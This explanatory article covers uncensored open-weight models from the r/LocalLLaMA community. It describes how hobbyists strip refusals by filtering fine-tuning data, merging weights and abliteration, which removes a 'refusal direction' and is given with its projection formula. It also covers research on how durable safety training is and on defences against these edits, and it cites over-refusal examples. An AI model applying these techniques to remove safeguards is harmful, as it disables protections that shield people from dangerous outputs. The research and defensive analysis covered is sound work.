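# Uncensored Models in the r/LocalLLaMA Community: Fine-Tunes, Merges and Abliteration

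## How hobbyists began making uncensored models: filtered fine-tunes and merges

Uncensored models are language models trained or altered to rarely refuse a request. The label comes from the hobbyists who make and share them, many on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. Since 2023 they have retrained models on data stripped of refusals and merged models. In 2024 they also began using abliteration, which edits a model to remove the internal signal behind its refusals.

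Hobbyists need open-weight models to make uncensored ones. A language model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT on its own servers and sells access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them at home and change them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A new model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If asked a question, it may produce four more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here mostly requests paired with good answers. The set can be surprisingly small. In *Hello Dolly*, the programmer Simon Willison described in March 2023 how the company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 base model that people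 found extremely hard to interact with. Databricks used 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a Stanford chat model, and the result felt much more like ChatGPT.

Models also learn to refuse at this stage. A base model has no settled habit of declining anything. Developers add one through safety training, in which they show the model example replies that decline harmful requests, or reward it for declining them. If a few tens of thousands of examples can give a model its whole conversational manner, a few hundred refusals among them can matter a good deal.

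### The forum

r/LocalLLaMA takes its name from LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody soon leaked the weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the access this gave small developers and the general public as unprecedented. It also mentioned a chatbot, nicknamed BasedGPT, which users had prompted into hate speech. On 11 March Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, treated LLaMA as proof that language models could run on consumer hardware. The next day a developer had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card.

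For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written on the forum between March 2023 and January 2025, excluding bots and deleted items. In April 2025 the forum ranked in the top 1% of Reddit by size. The news aggregator TokenFeed put its membership above 500,000 in an undated item, *r/LocalLLaMA hits 500k users, launches Discord for the serious crowd*. That figure is best treated as a minimum for today.

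Members now discuss any model that runs locally, whoever made it. They fine-tune models, compress them to fit ordinary computers, write the software that runs them and criticize each other's test results. Much of this work starts as someone's unfinished project. Lee and colleagues describe WizardVicunaLM, a chat model that one member posted along with a new training method but without the resources to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained it in three sizes and shared compressed copies on the forum. Uncensored models grew out of the same habit of taking someone else's release and changing the parts they didn't like.

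### Hartford's filter

The best-known early recipe came from *Uncensored Models*, published in May 2023 by Eric Hartford, a software engineer. It first explains why the open chat models of the time refused requests. Their makers had trained them on instruction datasets, typically built by putting questions to ChatGPT and saving the answers. Some of those answers were refusals, so the models learned when to refuse and even how to word it. They had indirectly picked up OpenAI's safety training, whether or not their makers wanted it.

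Hartford's example comes from the data used to train WizardLM, an open chat model. In a word puzzle, the user plays a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. In the saved answer, the assistant declines, saying that an AI assistant cannot help with espionage. This is an over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, and the dataset included it as an example of a good answer.

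Hartford adapted a script that others had written for the chat model Vicuna and deleted as many refusals and "biased answers" from the WizardLM data as could be found. Hartford then repeated WizardLM's original training on the remaining data, starting again from the LLaMA base model. WizardLM-Uncensored is therefore a separate fine-tune of LLaMA, not a copy of WizardLM with its refusals removed. The method is limited because it needs the original training data or something close to it, and companies that do their own safety training seldom publish that data.

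Hartford offered only one test of the new model, a request for a string of obscene insults. ChatGPT declined it, and Hartford told readers they would find the new model "much more compliant". Hartford did not count refusals before and after, or include the insult itself, which a reader complained about. The claim is believable because fine-tuned models imitate their examples. But when the model card for Quixi AI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* says that an uncensored model "has no guardrails", it describes an aim rather than a measured result.

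In a comment under the essay, one reader questioned the method's weak point, the removal of biased answers. The reader said refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how anyone could identify a biased answer, let alone automatically, and whether the filter would just introduce Hartford's own bias. The worry was concrete because Hartford had described ChatGPT as leaning liberal and progressive, and someone who holds that view will delete some political answers and keep others. The essay contains no test for bias that a person with different politics could apply and get the same list.

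Hartford's stated purpose only partly answers this. According to the model card, Hartford removed answers with "alignment / moralizing" so that people could later add any sort of alignment to the model. This assumes that a filtered model is neutral. But the remaining answers still came from ChatGPT, with its tone and its choice of what to mention, and deleting other answers doesn't correct them. The filter probably dealt with refusals as Hartford wanted, but the commenter has the stronger argument about bias.

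### Dolphin

On 2 July 2023 Hartford announced a larger project on the same principle. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, but had not released its training data. In *Dolphin*, Hartford reported rebuilding the dataset with a group of volunteers. They took tasks from FLANv2, a public collection of instructions, and paired about 1 million of them with answers from GPT-4 and about 3.5 million with answers from the cheaper GPT-3.5. Then they filtered out "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias".

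Hartford's card for the finished dataset, also called *Dolphin*, lists 842,610 GPT-4 examples and 2,625,353 from GPT-3.5. The clean-up had removed about a million examples, including refusals and duplicates, but Hartford gave no breakdown.

The 2023 plan was for users to train their own preferred alignment on top of Dolphin. Later versions require less work from users. In the model card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, leaves behaviour to the system prompt, which is text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. It can set a character, a mood or a list of rules. "You decide the alignment," the developers write. They give the mild example of a coding assistant instructed to answer only in the programming language Go, whatever the user asks for.

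In this arrangement, the limits on a model apply only while the prompt that sets them is in place, and anyone with the weights can replace that prompt. The card's test scores cover instruction-following, mathematics and general knowledge, but not how often the model refuses, with or without a prompt. People do use the model, though, and its card showed 92,782 downloads in a month, compared with 183 for the older WizardLM-13B-Uncensored.

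By 2026 the series had passed almost entirely from Hartford to others. Cognitive Computations now calls itself Quixi AI and directs people who want Dolphin to a separate organisation, dphn. In May 2026 Hartford still called himself Dolphin's creator but was busy with a new programming language. Dolphin's developers were still updating models. One recent model, dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, is a joint project with the chat service Venice.ai, which has made it the default for all its users. The developers again leave tone and rules to the system prompt. They also wrote a special prompt to make the model as uncensored as possible, which suggests that training alone had not achieved this.

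The starting point has also changed, from base models for WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin 3.0 to finished chat models for the newer X1 series. Featherless AI's *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025), the hosting company's page for the model, lists its parent as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version. For the largest Dolphin so far, at 405 billion weights, Dolphin's developers started from a chat model that the research institute AllenAI had built on Llama 3.1. Developers who start from a chat model have to overwrite any refusals it already has, whereas those who start from a base model can avoid teaching refusals in the first place.

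### Merging

Hobbyists have published large numbers of merges, which are new models made by combining the weights of two or more existing ones. Merging involves no training, so unlike filtering and retraining, it doesn't require a dataset or much computing.

The plainest way is to average. Take two models of identical shape, normally two fine-tunes of one base, and set each weight in the new model to the mean of the two old ones. Another way, task arithmetic, works with differences. Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tune, and what remains, the task vector, records everything the fine-tuning changed. A merger can then add several task vectors to the base, each at a chosen strength:

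merged weights = base weights + (strength₁ × task vector₁) + (strength₂ × task vector₂) + …

Refinements such as TIES and DARE trim the task vectors before combining them, so that they interfere less with each other. A language model passes text through a long series of processing layers, and hobbyists also stack layers from two different models, occasionally making a model larger than either parent. There is less theory behind this method, and people mostly test the result by chatting with it.

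Averaging two models' weights can undo much of the safety training in one of them. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, safety training raises it to 1.4, and someone else's role-play fine-tune of the same base lowers it to 0.8. The average is 1.1, which is only 0.1 above the base, compared with 0.4 after safety training. Averaging removes half of the 0.4 increase because the role-play model never had it, and half of the role-play model's 0.2 decrease removes another 0.1.

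Nobody in this example set out to remove anything. The sum shows how dilution can happen, but it does not measure refusals. A real model has billions of weights that act together, so keeping a quarter of the shift could leave anywhere from almost none of the refusals to nearly all of them.

Some experiments do find that merging dilutes safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports on two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, blended in steps with their own base models. As the share of base weights grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model produces toxic text, fell and then levelled off around the base models' own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper treats the base model as a "safety floor" because it is already public and, the paper argues, no blend can be less safe. That argument seems too hasty, because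 base models are hard to get useful answers from, and a blend that follows instructions well and rarely refuses could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either parent.

Subtracting the safety task vector from a safety-trained model can undo that training, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. In the example above, 1.4 minus 0.4 is 1.0 again. But merging can also protect refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new task tends to weaken safety training, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging the fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning reduced the damage while improving performance on the task. Some merges favour one model's training over the other's. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports in its subtitle that "refusal overwrites recognition", after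 a small model trained to recognise harmful requests was merged with one trained to refuse them.

So the effect depends on which models are merged. Hammoud and colleagues had found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that one misaligned model can compromise a merge of otherwise well-behaved models. The most useful follow-up is *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), in which Ma, Shi and colleagues varied the merged models one at a time. They merged each of three safety-trained chat models with a harmless mathematics fine-tune and, separately, with a public uncensored one. They used four merging methods at five strengths, which produced 120 merges. Each merge received 400 harmful requests, and a reply counted as compliance only if two automatic judges both rated it unsafe.

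| Chat model | Complied before merging | With the maths fine-tune | With the uncensored fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48% | 51–65% (range for both fine-tunes) | 51–65% (range for both fine-tunes) |

The uncensored ingredient made a large difference, but the choice of merging method made almost none, with all four methods within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The highest figures for the uncensored ingredient need some care, because task arithmetic at full strength rebuilds the uncensored model by adding back its entire difference from the base model. The results at lower strengths are better evidence, since compliance on Qwen and Llama rose with every increase in strength. The apparent safety gain from mathematics is mostly not real. Ma and colleagues traced it largely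 to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

Mistral was the exception. It complied with nearly half the requests before any merging, and merging in the mathematics fine-tune then weakened its refusals about as much as merging in the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training that any merge will erode, which is a reasonable guess but rests on one model. If they are right, a hobbyist who only wants better role-play can lose a model's refusals by choosing one uncensored parent, or lose many of them by merging almost anything into a model with weak safety training.

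## Experiments on the refusal direction, and what abliteration removes

Abliteration came out of research on how models produce refusals, which people don't need to understand to filter training data or merge models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In every model, they found a single pattern of internal activity that they could remove to stop most refusals or add to cause them. They posted a preview on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in April 2024 and published the paper in June.

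### Finding and removing the direction

A model's weights stay the same between requests, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change each time. The model splits the text into words and pieces of words and gives each piece a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer performs a computation on the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the model uses its final contents to choose the next word.

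One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues gave each model a few hundred requests, some harmful and some harmless, and recorded the activations just before the reply began. They then subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Whatever the two groups have in common, such as being instructions in English, largely cancels out. The arrow that remains is the candidate refusal direction. Shrink it to length one, call it r, and this formula removes it from any activations x:

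x' = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x means multiplying the matching entries of r and x and adding the results, which measures how far x points along r. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (2, 1), then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The part of x along r is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). Since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, x' has no component along r. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged.

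The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests is only a correlation. The requests might also differ in topic or wording, and the direction might track that instead of refusal. Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it to refuse, but this test is weak by itself because many kinds of damage could stop a model from refusing, including damage that makes its output incoherent. Arditi and colleagues therefore also added the direction to the activations for harmless requests. If a model then politely refuses a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

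Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies. Since that cannot show whether a reply is coherent or harmful, they also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to label each reply safe or unsafe.

Removing the refusal direction r from activations requires intervening every time the model runs. Applying the same subtraction to the weights that layers use to write to the residual stream makes the removal permanent, because the layers can no longer write anything along r. Hobbyists later named this edit abliteration. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no special software, and every copy of it includes the edit.

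The edited models still refused some requests. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt but only 22.6% under its default one, which tells the model to avoid harmful and unethical answers. The edit seems to have removed a trained tendency to refuse while leaving the model able to follow a written instruction to refuse. The Qwen models, whose default prompt doesn't mention safety, showed no such gap. The 79.9% figure is the relevant one for hobbyists, who can delete the system prompt.

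### How the community took it up

Hobbyists used the method before the paper came out. A hobbyist called FailSpy made an edited copy of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, which Featherless AI's page *failspy/llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates to 7 May 2024. In the *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy credited the April forum post for the method and warned that the model might still refuse, misunderstand requests or lecture people about ethics.

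"Abliterated" blends "ablate" (remove) with "obliterated". FailSpy probably coined the word. The developer hexgrad credited FailSpy with it in January 2025, but apologized in case that was wrong. On 13 June 2024 the machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial that drew on FailSpy's work and presented the method to hobbyists in general. Abliteration is appealing because, unlike Hartford's filter, it needs no training run.

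In the same January post, hexgrad linked to an r/LocalLLaMA thread complaining that abliteration "fails to uncensor models". One possible reason is that a system prompt like Llama-2's can bring refusals back. Another is that an edited model may stop apologising without starting to help, which counting stock refusal phrases will miss. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a hobbyist's comparison in which phrase-matching found three to five refusals per 100 prompts, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33.

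A model may also fail to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge. In a thread about DeepSeek's models and Chinese political topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, hexgrad took the view that the knowledge had to be somewhere in the weights, behind a trained refusal. Someone replied that the training data probably lacked anything that wasn't widely discussed. Abliteration can only help where the knowledge is in the weights and a trained refusal blocks it.

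### What the edit costs

Arditi and colleagues compared the largest model in each family before and after the edit, and scores barely changed on most standard tests, including those of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that have popular but false answers, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The edited models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it.

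Later measurements of the same edit have tended to show larger losses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed the standard direction from seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then searched for directions that would stop refusals while changing replies to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing these directions instead reduced the loss by 40% on average, so a good part of it comes from a rough estimate of the direction rather than from the absence of refusals.

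Popular releases show the same pattern. In 2026 a LessWrong writer tested an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. It scored 0.7 points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 5.8 or 6.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, depending on the scoring method.

Multiple-choice scores may understate the problem. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, another LessWrong post, reports a shift of only a few points when edited models chose from fixed answers, but a twelve-point rise in asserted falsehoods when they wrote freely. The models' internal knowledge of what was true appeared intact. Arditi and colleagues had pointed out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse. Correcting a popular belief is a little like refusing to go along with it, so removing refusals could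 plausibly make models correct false beliefs less often, though these scores can't establish the cause.

The "KL" in that title is a number that people who abliterate models use as a quality check. It measures how far the edited model's word predictions on harmless requests have drifted from the original's, often only for the first word of a reply. According to the post, this check cannot detect the extra falsehoods. Young's tests also found that a small drift in the first word did not guarantee a small loss of ability. Abliteration can also change behavior unrelated to refusal. Young cites an experiment in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that no model had refused.

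Published models also vary widely, and their labels are unreliable. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a community project, compared 23 modified versions of one small Google model with the original. On 400 HarmBench requests, compliance ranged from 30.8%, the same as the original, to 100%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores ranged from 60.4% to 89.0%, compared with 87.0% for the original. Four of the 23 were not abliterations, and three more combined abliteration with fine-tuning. One of the four was advertised as having an uncensored lineage but refused as often as the original.

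The original model complied with all 100 requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the test. Without them, it complied with 23 of 300 requests, or about 8%, so the more successful edits raised compliance by more than the overall rates suggest. The lowest mathematics score is partly due to formatting, because that model scored 81.0% when any final number counted as an answer, whether or not it was in the required format. Gains of a point or two over the original could easily be due to chance.

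Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it good at the task. Young cites one experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert security flaws into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Abliteration gives a model no new knowledge, so it matters most in models that are already capable, where refusal may have been the main obstacle to a useful answer.

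### One direction or several

A model may have several refusal directions, even though removing one usually works. The main evidence comes from Wollschläger and colleagues, who found what they call cones, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. In the largest cones, five directions are at right angles to one another, and any combination of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The evidence is weaker for larger cones, where more of the sampled combinations barely worked, especially in small models.

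Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because every layer transforms its input. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, another at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. Removing four of them together made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests than removing the standard direction did.

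A search through thousands of dimensions may turn up directions the model never uses by itself, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by adding optimised strings of text to harmful requests. The strings weakened one of the new directions through the input alone and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so the model's own processing of text does at least reach that direction. However, the researchers trained all the directions towards the same target replies, generated with the standard direction, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that are really different.

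By contrast, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that using two, three or five directions worked little better than using one for refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. But different ways of calculating the direction produced different directions that worked about equally well, as Wollschläger and colleagues would expect.

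The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who wants to stop refusals needs only one direction that works, even if others would work too. One guess that fits both sets of results is that several signals add up, and the model refuses when the total is high enough. Removing one large signal would then often be enough, and removing more would help further, as it did in Gemma 2 2B.

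A single direction does not control all refusals. Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even with five directions removed, Llama kept refusing and Qwen's replies became incoherent. The direction behind safety refusals also had little effect on these refusals. This only partly supports the reading that Llama-2's system prompt is a separate route to refusal, because a short instruction to decline harmful requests did not protect the models Wang and colleagues tested.

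Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, take a position in between. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that treat the model as if it had a body. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The style of refusal depended on the direction added, with one producing warnings about illegality and another short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise describes partly separate directions that change the reason a model gives for declining.

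Removing a direction had less uniform effects than adding one. On a mixed set of requests, removing the direction for a single category usually stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals, while removing one calculated from all 11 categories stopped between 69.5% and 87.1%. Removing the safety direction brought over-refusal close to zero, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. This is good for most users, because a model that cannot open an attachment should say so. An edit based only on harmful requests mostly preserves that ability.

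### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect and left open what it represents. They calculated it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it might represent harm itself, in which case abliteration would make a model worse at telling the two apart. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the refusal direction mostly does not represent harm. They found a second direction, for harmfulness, at the last word of the user's request. The refusal signal appears slightly later, in the formatting between the request and the reply.

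In their central experiment, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction makes a model decline a request without changing its judgment of that request.

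A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reasonably objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the experiment may not show refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction works at a shallow level, by prompting words that express refusal, and that such words depend on the context. This reply weakens their conclusion, because "No" is also the correct answer about a harmless request. A push towards negative words would therefore produce it whether or not the model's judgment had changed. The experiment shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model's judgment survives.

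Other evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately is stronger. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal remains. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal. They used that signal to build a detector. On one Qwen2 model, it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to detect harmful content. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity varies from layer to layer in five model families.

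An abliterated model may therefore still detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. The fine-tuning result suggests this, but abliteration could damage the harm signal more than fine-tuning does, because the direction it removes is calculated by comparing harmful and harmless requests and may contain some of both the harm and refusal signals. The damage would then depend on how much the two signals' directions overlap in the edited layers.

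## Tests of whether safety training can be made to last

Researchers knew that safety training was fragile before anyone found the refusal direction. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that further training could wear down a chat model's refusals even when the new examples looked harmless. The same year Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish deliberately used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. Young describes both attacks as cheap.

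These results may mean that developers in 2023 trained their models badly, in which case later models should do better. Or any safeguard that consists of refusing may be weak, because people who hold the weights can train or edit refusal away like any other behaviour. One way to find out is to attack older and newer models in the same way and see which keep more of their refusals.

### Older and newer models under the same attack

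Young compared older and newer models in November 2026. The developer of a newer removal method had claimed that ordinary abliteration was "woefully inadequate" on the latest models, and Young expected newer models to be harder to edit with any method. The test used five pairs of models, two from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

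Young applied three or four direction-based edits to each model, all variations on removing the refusal direction, and one optimisation-based edit. The optimisation-based edit adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones. For each edit, software tried many versions, discarded those that changed replies to harmless requests too much, and kept the version with the fewest refusals.

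Each edited model then received a separate set of 972 harmful requests, and an automatic judge called WildGuard labelled the replies. A model's residual refusal is the share of requests it still refuses after being edited. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
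|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, larger models | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, smaller models | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The results don't show that newer safety training is generally harder to remove. That would require clearly positive values throughout the last two columns, and only the Qwen pairs come close. OLMo best fits the claim about ordinary abliteration, since one direction-based edit left the older model refusing 3.6% of requests and the newer one 65.0%. But the optimisation-based edit reduced the newer OLMo's refusal rate to 10.8%.

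Testing only one editing method can make a model's safety training look more durable than it is. One direction-based edit did not reduce refusals in the newer Gemma model, which refused 89.3% of the requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimisation-based edit reduced the refusal rate to 0.6%.

The pairs differ for several reasons, and Young could separate only some of them. The newer Qwen and Mistral models refused more before editing, which may explain part of the refusal that remained afterward. Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores some of the removed direction. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, refusal after editing fell in all four Gemma and OLMo models, but the newer OLMo still refused 57 points more than the older one.

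Something else must therefore protect the newer OLMo from that edit. It may be variety in how the model opens its refusals. Teaching a much smaller OLMo model to open its refusals in more varied ways made removing a single direction less effective, but Young did not test whether this explains the results for the larger models.

The choice of test requests mattered too. Gemma's small increase after direction-based edits came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on those requests, but 6.8 points lower on the 772 requests from public collections.

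Chance is a bigger problem, because the software's search is partly random and Young ran it only once for each of the eight larger models. A second run on the two smaller models changed residual refusal in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. It also reduced the 14.2-point difference in the table's bottom right corner to zero. Young estimated the variation between runs in two ways. Only OLMo's increase after direction-based edits was, by both estimates, too large to attribute to chance.

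Nobody has checked WildGuard's labels for edited models against human labels, so they may also be wrong. WildGuard's developer also makes OLMo and trained both on some of the same data. A second judge put OLMo's increase at 32.3 points, which is reassuring, but two automatic judges can make the same mistake. Another classifier rated only about three-quarters of the replies that weren't refusals as harmful. Young also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and that reasoning can lead a model to refuse.

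These limits make it hard to say which pair changed and by how much, but they matter less for the larger question of whether safety training can be made to last. Before editing, the five newer models refused between 74% and 90% of the requests, and for each of them at least one edit reduced that to 18% or less. The most resistant model was Gemma 2, an older one, whose lowest refusal rate after editing was 26.6%.

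A more determined attacker could probably do better than Young. Of eight edited models already published by other people, four refused less than Young's best version of the same model. On the newer large Qwen, the published model had a refusal rate of 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's, and had lost almost none of its general ability. Young's searches on the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one, on a single data-centre processor.

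### Training refusals to survive

Young tested ordinary releases, whose developers may not have tried to make refusals hard to remove. Researchers who did try have reported much better results, and Young collects several of them.

One defence is to simulate the attack during training. The developer suppresses the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway, so it has to learn another way to refuse. Yu, Do and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), reducing the success rate of attacks that remove the direction from 53% to 10%. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suppressed the direction at random during fine-tuning and cut attack success by about 95%.

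Another defence trains models on longer refusals. Models usually refuse in a short stock phrase, which concentrates the refusal signal at the start of the reply. Longer refusals spread that signal over many more words. After abliteration, models trained this way lost at most 10% of their refusals, while ordinary models lost 70% to 80%.

Developers can also try to mislead attackers by planting decoy directions that distort the comparison between harmful and harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, this cut one automated attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

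A related proposal assumes that attackers will remove the refusals, and trains the model so that it then gives mostly false answers to hazardous requests. This might frustrate someone with bad intentions, but a toxicologist using an edited model would get the same false answers with no warning, whereas a refusal would at least show that information was missing.

These percentages come from different attacks and different ways of counting, so they can't show which defence is best. Most of the defences are also designed against attackers who look for a refusal direction. The optimisation-based edit in Young's study doesn't look for one, and Young recommends testing the defences against it. Some defences built against fine-tuning failed against abliteration, so protection against one attack may not carry over to another.

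Timing also favours the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that developers who have released a model's weights can no longer improve its safeguards as people find weaknesses. The safeguards therefore have to withstand methods invented after the release.

### Safety data in pre-training

All the defences above start from a finished chat model. Developers can instead start building in safety during pre-training, the first stage, which produces a base model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a small model, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion weights), that differed in their training data.

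Agnihotri and colleagues compared six versions of a model. The first learned from an unfiltered mixture of text, and the second only from text that classifiers rated safe. The third also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. The other three built on the third by adding tags that mark text as harmful or safe, example refusals, or both. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, then removed a refusal direction and repeated the requests. ChatGPT-5 labelled the replies, and its labels had closely matched those of two people on a small sample.

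Before the edit, the version with rewritten passages refused more harmful requests than any other version, but the edit removed many of those refusals. Adding tags made the loss much smaller, adding example refusals also helped, and the version with both lost the least. The models rarely refused harmless requests, before or after the edit.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal through the model and makes it harder to remove. This is plausible, but they inferred the spread from refusal counts. They also say that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise, but none of the six versions was trained that way, and adding refusals to the rewritten passages made the model more robust.

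The attack may also have been too weak to reveal much. It removed one direction, calculated in one way. It had no effect on Qwen3, a larger model included for comparison, although Young's edits removed most of the refusals from two later Qwen models. The results suggest that safety data in pre-training helped a very small model resist a simple edit.

In this experiment, the version trained only on filtered, safe text also lost refusals after the edit. Filtering is meant to limit what a model learns, so counting refusals doesn't show whether it worked. A model that has never read about a dangerous subject can agree to help and still have nothing useful to offer, yet a refusal count would make it look unsafe.

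### Refusing and not knowing

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that learned the material but refuse to provide it. If a model never learned the material, removing its refusals can't uncover it. One commenter suspected that DeepSeek's models had never learned the material on Chinese political topics.

Developers have tried two ways of producing this kind of ignorance. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, while filtering removes the material from the pre-training data. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews both and is unfavorable to unlearning, which researchers have reversed by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. That is very little material for learning a technical subject, so the model probably still had the knowledge, hidden much as safety training hides it. Attempts to suppress whole concepts inside a model,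 such as violence, have often been reversible too.

Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering training data prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though they still call the protections for such models immature overall. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it, because deleting a direction from the model or fine-tuning it on a few compliant replies can't bring that knowledge back. This is much harder for someone who wanted the model because they lacked the material.

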